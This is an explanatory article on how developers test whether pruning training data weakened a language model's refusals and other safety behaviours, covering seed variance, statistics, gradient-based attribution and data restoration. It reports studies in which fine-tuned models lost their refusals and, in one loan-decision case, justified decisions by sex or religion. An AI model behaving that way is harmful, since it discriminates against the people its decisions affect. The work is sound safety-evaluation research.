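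R − F combines the effects of fewer training steps and less varied data. To separate them, the developer can train another model on the full dataset but stop after 150 steps, shortening the learning-rate schedule to match. That model differs from the random-subset model in the variety of examples and from the ordinary full-data model in the length of training. The developer could also train on the subset for 1,500 steps, but the model would then see every example thirty times and might overfit.

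Shorter training can make a model look safer. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of training models to refuse chosen kinds of request, found that more training could reduce over-refusal while increasing compliance with harmful requests, though not at every step. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned models on data with no safety examples, harmfulness either rose or stayed level with further passes over the data. A model trained on pruned data might therefore refuse more than the full-data model only because it trained for less time and lost less of its earlier safety training, which could hide a loss caused by the missing examples.

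### Why the starting model is the wrong reference

Fine-tuning a chat model often weakens its refusals even when nobody has pruned the data. Comparing the pruned-data model with the original, which developers already have, would avoid training on the full dataset, but it can't separate the effect of pruning from that of fine-tuning. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) present SafeTune, software for measuring and repairing safety losses from fine-tuning. They fine-tuned four chat models on up to five kinds of harmless data and measured refusals of harmful requests on seven benchmarks. The average refusal rate fell in 15 of the 16 resulting models. The table shows the change in percentage points.

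| Starting model | Mathematics | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3 4B | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

If a developer fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a pruned version of the general instructions and it refused 40 points less often than before, pruning might have contributed nothing, since fine-tuning on the unpruned data had the same effect. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smallest changes may be noise, but falls of 20 to 60 points are hard to explain that way.

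A behavior can also disappear from both the full-data and pruned-data models. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on ordinary harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts that pressed it to break fair-lending rules, refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that justified a decision by traits such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. If both models behaved like this, comparing them would show no regression. The developer would still need to fix the problem, but restoring pruned examples would probably not help.

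Fraser and colleagues used another control to test whether the data or fine-tuning itself makes the model more harmful. They kept the questions in two instruction datasets, replaced the human-written answers with the starting model's own, and fine-tuned the model on the result. Harmfulness rose much less than with the original answers, which suggests that the increase came mainly from the unfamiliar content or format of the data rather than from the mechanics of training.

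### Why more prompts can't remove seed variation

The nine-point spread between seeds that Fraser and colleagues found was the largest among their 150 fine-tuned checkpoints. If a full-data model had happened to land at the safer end and a pruned-data model at the other, a developer would have seen a large safety loss unrelated to the data. In *Safety for Whom?*, two seeds of matched 8-billion-parameter models differed by up to 8.0 points in over-refusal and 2.3 points in unsafe answers to harmful requests.

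Sampling is a separate source of noise. Larsen found that the verdict on 18% to 28% of harmful prompts changed when the same model answered again with a different sampling seed or temperature. Collecting more answers from each model averages out this noise but not the variation between training runs.

A short calculation shows the difference. Let v be the variance in failure rates between training seeds, p the failure rate, N the number of prompts each model answers and S the number of models trained on each dataset. If every model gets its own prompts:

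standard error of the difference = √(2 × [v + p(1 − p)/N] / S)

Increasing N shrinks only the second term in the brackets, while increasing S shrinks both. The table assumes a failure rate of 10% and a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds.

| Models per dataset | Prompts per model | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 3.4 points |
| 1 | 5,000 | 2.9 points |
| 1 | 50,000 | 2.8 points |
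| 5 | 100 | 2.3 points |
| 5 | 500 | 1.5 points |

With one model per dataset, no number of prompts can bring the standard error below 2.8 points. Five models answering 100 prompts each give a smaller standard error than one model answering 50,000. The paired tests on prompts described earlier have the same limit. They can establish that two particular models differ, but not whether retraining would reverse the difference.

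The number of models also limits the strength of the evidence. If pruning made no difference, every split of the trained models into two equal groups would be equally likely. With three models per dataset there are 20 splits, so even if all three pruned-data models do worse than all three full-data models, the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. With five per dataset it is 1/252. A developer needs six per dataset (1/924) to meet the Bonferroni threshold for 44 slices (0.0011). Naming a few critical slices in advance loosens that threshold, so the developer needs fewer training runs as well as fewer prompts.

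### Pruning pretraining data needs several pretraining runs

Seeds matter more when the developer prunes pretraining data, because every comparison then involves separate pretraining runs. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo et al., 2026) measured the effect of seeds in 150 models of 1 billion parameters. The models came from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets, and each run was given the same safety training with two different seeds. Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

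The choice of dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the models failed, the pretraining run for 32%, and the safety-training seed for 19%. These figures imply a standard deviation of about 2 points from the safety-training seed alone, as in the table above. With one model per dataset, the developer would rank the safety of two datasets in the wrong order in 23.4% of comparisons, judged against the average of all six models. The standard error for a single model was 3.44 points, and using three pretraining runs reduced it to 1.99.

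The prompts a model fails on depend even more on the run. Chang and colleagues calculated each model's failure rate on every prompt, then correlated these rates between pairs of models.

| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The dataset, but not the run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Of the prompts that broke one model at least nine times out of ten, only 60.9% did the same to a model from another run on identical data. When the full-data model handles a prompt and the pruned-data model doesn't, the cause will therefore often be variation between training runs rather than the missing data, so failure rates for whole slices are better evidence.

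Reusing the same seed doesn't solve the problem. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed, the models correlated at 0.844, much closer to the correlation between models from separate runs than between models from a shared run. Tiny differences in how graphics processors carry out calculations were enough to change the course of training.

The high correlation in the table's first row is encouraging for developers who prune only fine-tuning data. If all their models start from one pretrained model, much of the variation disappears. Developers who prune pretraining data may have to run the comparison on small models, because pretraining one model with 7 billion parameters can take about 15,000 hours of processor time. Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern at 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters, but nobody has shown that it holds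 for much larger models.

### Counting safety examples before training

Counting the examples of each behavior that survive pruning helps a developer choose test slices, and can also reveal a likely loss before any training. The count should cover behaviors as well as subjects. For example, a filter that keeps 10% of a dataset could keep hundreds of refusals about self-harm but remove every answer that gives a helpline number.

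| Behavior | Examples before | Expected after | Actual after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to help with weapons | 4,000 | 400 | 310 |
| Directs people in crisis to help | 60 | 6 | 1 |
| Warns about mixing medicines | 20 | 2 | 0 |

Weapon refusals lost the most examples, but 310 remain. Keeping a random 10% of the data would leave one or no crisis referrals only about 1.4% of the time, so the filter probably removes these conversations disproportionately, and the developer should find out why. The loss of all 20 medicine warnings may be due to chance, but the developer should still flag it. No study has established a minimum number of examples that works for every behavior, but a few hundred can be enough for some common kinds of refusal.

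Labels for rare behaviors need checking by hand. If a classifier wrongly labels one in 1,000 of 50,000 examples as a medicine warning, it adds about 50 false warnings to the 20 real ones. The count after pruning could then look adequate even if no real warnings remained.

*Follow the Gradient* shows how unevenly a filter can remove safety data. The table compares the removal rates of the study's own filter with those of a language model that scored each example for safety. Each removed 20% of the whole dataset.

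| Part of Tülu 3 | Removed by the study's filter | Removed by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak (safety) | 39.4% | 32.8% |
| WildGuardMix (safety) | 41.0% | 44.3% |
| Hard-coded answers | 54.2% | 87.5% |
| NuminaMath (mathematics) | 7.9% | 15.4% |
| PersonaHub | 9.2% | 15.5% |

Both filters were meant to make the trained model safer, yet both removed safety examples at well above the average rate. In one published pair of examples, the study's filter removed a bare refusal and kept a refusal that also suggested a legal alternative. The resulting models resisted attacks better than models trained on the full dataset, so a low count of examples is a reason to test a behavior but doesn't prove that the model lost it. But the study measured only general safety, so some specific behaviors may have gotten worse without being detected.

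### Scoring examples by their effect on safety

Attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a behavior. The most direct method would be to remove one example, retrain the model and measure the change, but repeating this for a million examples would take too much compute. Most methods use gradients instead. An example's gradient shows how training on it would shift the model's parameters, so training on two examples with similar gradients would shift the parameters in similar directions.

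The filter in *Follow the Gradient* compares each training example with a collection of unsafe answers:

score = gradient of the training example · gradient of the unsafe answers

The dot product is large when the two gradients point the same way. To reduce the computation, the method calculates gradients only for the last four blocks of layers in a small model, and compresses them. Scoring all 939,343 examples in Tülu 3 against 43,469 unsafe answers took about an hour on eight processors.

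One test used models that had become harmful on many subjects after training on insecure code. The researchers tested whether the score could separate 6,000 insecure programs from 6,000 similar but secure ones. Given one of each, the score ranked the insecure program higher 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model. Guessing would give 50%. The retraining experiment with random removal, described above, is stronger evidence because it shows that deleting the highest-scoring examples changed how models behaved.

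Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, score examples against two directions. They fine-tune one copy of a model on unsafe answers and give another copy safety training. The change in each copy's parameters gives a danger direction and a safety direction. An example's score is then:

risk = sum over layers of [similarity of its update to danger − similarity of its update to safety]

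To test the scores, they ranked two ordinary instruction datasets by risk and took five sets of 1,000 examples from across each ranking. They then fine-tuned a separate model on each set. With Qwen3-8B and one of the datasets, the attack success rate was 71.3% for the riskiest set, then 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6% as the sets became safer. The rate fell at every step in 10 of 12 such tests. Scores from the 8-billion-parameter model also put the sets in the right order for a 32-billion-parameter model, so a developer could calculate the scores on a smaller model first.

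An example's length can distort such scores. Without a correction that puts all updates on the same scale, examples with short answers got higher risk scores, and the set with mid-range scores proved more harmful than the set with the highest scores. Refusals tend to be short, so an uncorrected score could mark them as dangerous and lead a developer to prune them.

Both methods look for examples that damage safety, but a developer investigating a lost behavior needs to find the discarded examples that supported it. In principle, the developer can reverse the comparison by collecting the full-data model's good answers on the affected slice and looking for discarded examples with similar gradients. *Follow the Gradient* suggests using its scores to give more weight to data that teaches safe behavior, but neither study tested whether the reversed comparison identifies the examples behind a specific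 loss. It is best to treat the matches as candidates to test in a retraining experiment.

### Why individual scores can miss a group

Suppose twenty similar conversations teach a model to direct people in crisis to help. If a developer removes any one of them, the model hardly changes because the other nineteen still teach the behavior. A score that measures the effect of removing a single conversation is therefore close to zero for each one, and so is the sum of the scores, yet removing all twenty could eliminate the behavior. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a 2022 survey, notes that the total effect of a group of related examples can be much larger than the sum of their individual effects.

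Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, compared summed influence scores with the actual effects of removing groups of training examples. The two correlated surprisingly well on a range of datasets, even where the scores were far off on the size of the effect. Their mathematical analysis showed that this correlation depends on the data and needn't hold in general. Summed scores may therefore be useful for ranking large groups, but a low total doesn't show that losing a small group of near-duplicates had little effect.

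Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for how examples overlap. In simplified form:

effect of removing a group ≈ sum of individual effects + ½ × sum of interactions over all pairs

An interaction is positive when two examples push the model in similar ways. The number of pairs grows with the square of the group's size, so the interaction term can be larger than the sum of the individual effects. In an invented example, the effect is measured on the model's loss for a set of good crisis answers, which rises as the model assigns those answers lower probability. If removing each of the twenty conversations on its own has an effect of 0.001, the simple sum is 0.02. If each of the 400 pairs (counting both orders and each conversation with itself) has an interaction of 0.0005, the interaction term, which is half the sum of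 these interactions, adds 0.1. The estimated effect is then 0.12, six times the simple sum.

The new estimate tracked the results of retraining substantially better than the simple sum did on six combinations of dataset and small model. The models were all classifiers, and the largest was a small image network. Heo and colleagues also used their method to choose instruction data for Llama 3.1 8B, where it beat earlier methods on five of seven tasks, but that experiment did not test whether the method can predict the loss of safety behaviors. Retraining without the whole group remains the clearest test of such predictions.

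### Removing a category and putting it back

Once the counts or scores point to a category, the developer can test it with four kinds of training run, each with several seeds.

| Training set | What the run tests |
|---|---|
| Full data without the category | Whether the behavior depends on these examples |
| Full data without equally many random examples | Whether removing any examples would have the same effect |
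| Pruned data with the category restored | Whether these examples repair the loss |
| Pruned data with equally many other discarded examples | Whether restoring any examples would repair it |

The case is strongest when removing the category from the full dataset causes the loss, restoring it to the pruned set repairs the loss, and neither random change has much effect. If restoring the category repairs the loss but removing it doesn't cause one, other examples in the full dataset were probably also teaching the behavior, and pruning removed those too. If removing the category causes the loss but restoring it doesn't repair it, the model may need something else that pruning discarded, or more training steps.

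If a model regains a safety behavior after the removed data is restored, that alone is weak evidence that the missing data caused the loss. Adding refusal examples usually makes a model refuse more, whatever weakened its refusals. And when a developer retrains only because one model scored badly, the new model will tend to score better just from the change of seed. Developers should therefore compare the restored models with models newly trained on the pruned data, not with the one that prompted the investigation.

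The model trained without the category can double as the positive control for red-teamers.

*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) reports a leave-one-category-out experiment in which safety changed dramatically but task accuracy hardly changed. The system attaches a small safety module to a fine-tuned model that decides whether the model should answer or refuse each prompt. A separate network learns to generate these modules from models fine-tuned on 18 datasets. The researchers removed one category of dataset at a time from this network's training and tested the resulting modules on four Llama 3 8B models fine-tuned on other data.

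| Category removed | Datasets left | Task accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 61.6% | 0.05% |
| Dialogue and chat | 16 | 61.4% | 0.05% |
| Mathematics and code | 15 | 61.3% | 0.08% |
| Question answering and reading | 15 | 61.0% | 0.15% |
| Instruction following | 12 | 61.4% | 4.88% |

Removing the instruction-following datasets raised the rate of harmful answers about a hundredfold but lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. Removing the question-answering datasets lowered accuracy three times as much but affected safety far less. Someone who chose which category to drop based on its effect on accuracy could therefore have made the worst choice for safety.

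The datasets trained the generator of a safety module, not the model that answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the same would happen to a language model trained on pruned data. Instruction following was also the largest category, with six datasets, while the others had two or three each. In a related test, Aliev and colleagues found that their method coped with losing up to four datasets but got much worse when more were removed. Some of the increase may therefore come from the number of datasets removed, and a run without six randomly chosen datasets would have helped to check this.

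### Choosing which examples to restore

Restoring everything would undo the savings from pruning, so a developer needs to know which examples help most. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) studied this by adding small numbers of examples from Bianchi and colleagues' safety dataset to 20,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuning Llama 2 7B. The paper's method, behavior-aware sampling, keeps only examples in which a harmful request gets a refusal, then takes equal numbers from each category of harm. The table shows attack success rates on a benchmark of harmful prompts strengthened with jailbreaks.

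| Safety examples added | Chosen at random | Equal numbers per category | Refusals only, equal numbers per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 49.5% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 37.1% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 23.4% | 20.4% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 8.4% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.4% | 6.3% |

Choosing examples carefully helped most with sets of 100 or 150. With 500 examples, the differences were within the reported uncertainty. The risk of over-refusal is another reason to restore a small, well-chosen set.

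The method's first step discards answers that aren't refusals, which suits a model that has stopped refusing. It would be wrong for a model that has stopped giving helpline numbers or warning about medicines, since those answers often aren't refusals. The developer should filter for the missing behavior, then restore examples spread across the situations that call for it.

*MOSAIC* (Dou and Yang, 2026) uses slice results to choose the next training mix. After each round, an AI agent reads how often and how the model failed on each slice, then divides a budget of one million tokens among data on safety in long conversations, harmless requests that sound risky, and instruction following. Every round starts from the same Llama 3.1 8B model, so earlier training can't affect the result. After five rounds, the researchers compared the model with one trained on a random mix of the same size.

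| Test | Starting model | Random mix | MOSAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming, successful attacks | 76.0% | 1.0% | 15.0% |
| Crescendo, successful attacks | 91.0% | 17.0% | 63.0% |
| XSTest, harmless requests refused | 7.2% | 18.0% | 5.2% |
| PHTest, harmless requests refused | 11.0% | 36.3% | 9.3% |
| IFEval, instructions followed | 74.7% | 47.3% | 78.2% |

MOSAIC produced the more useful model, but the random mix resisted attacks much better. A developer who mainly wants to restore a lost safety behavior might not accept a method that lets 63% of one type of attack succeed. The agent was balancing three goals, so a developer would need to set a minimum score for each critical slice to stop it from accepting a low score there to improve scores elsewhere.

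The search also shows how hard it is to attribute a change in score to the data without repeated runs. The last three rounds split the budget among the three datasets in the same proportions, but the safety score, on a scale from 1 to 5, went from 4.46 to 3.97 and then to 4.67. Dou and Yang attribute these changes to which examples the agent chose within each dataset, but each round had only one training run, so a different seed might explain part of them. They also acknowledge that some high-risk slices had too few cases to support firm conclusions, and lost behaviors are most likely to be in those slices. A developer who uses slice results to choose which data to restore should write new prompts for the final comparison, because that data was chosen to improve results on the old ones.
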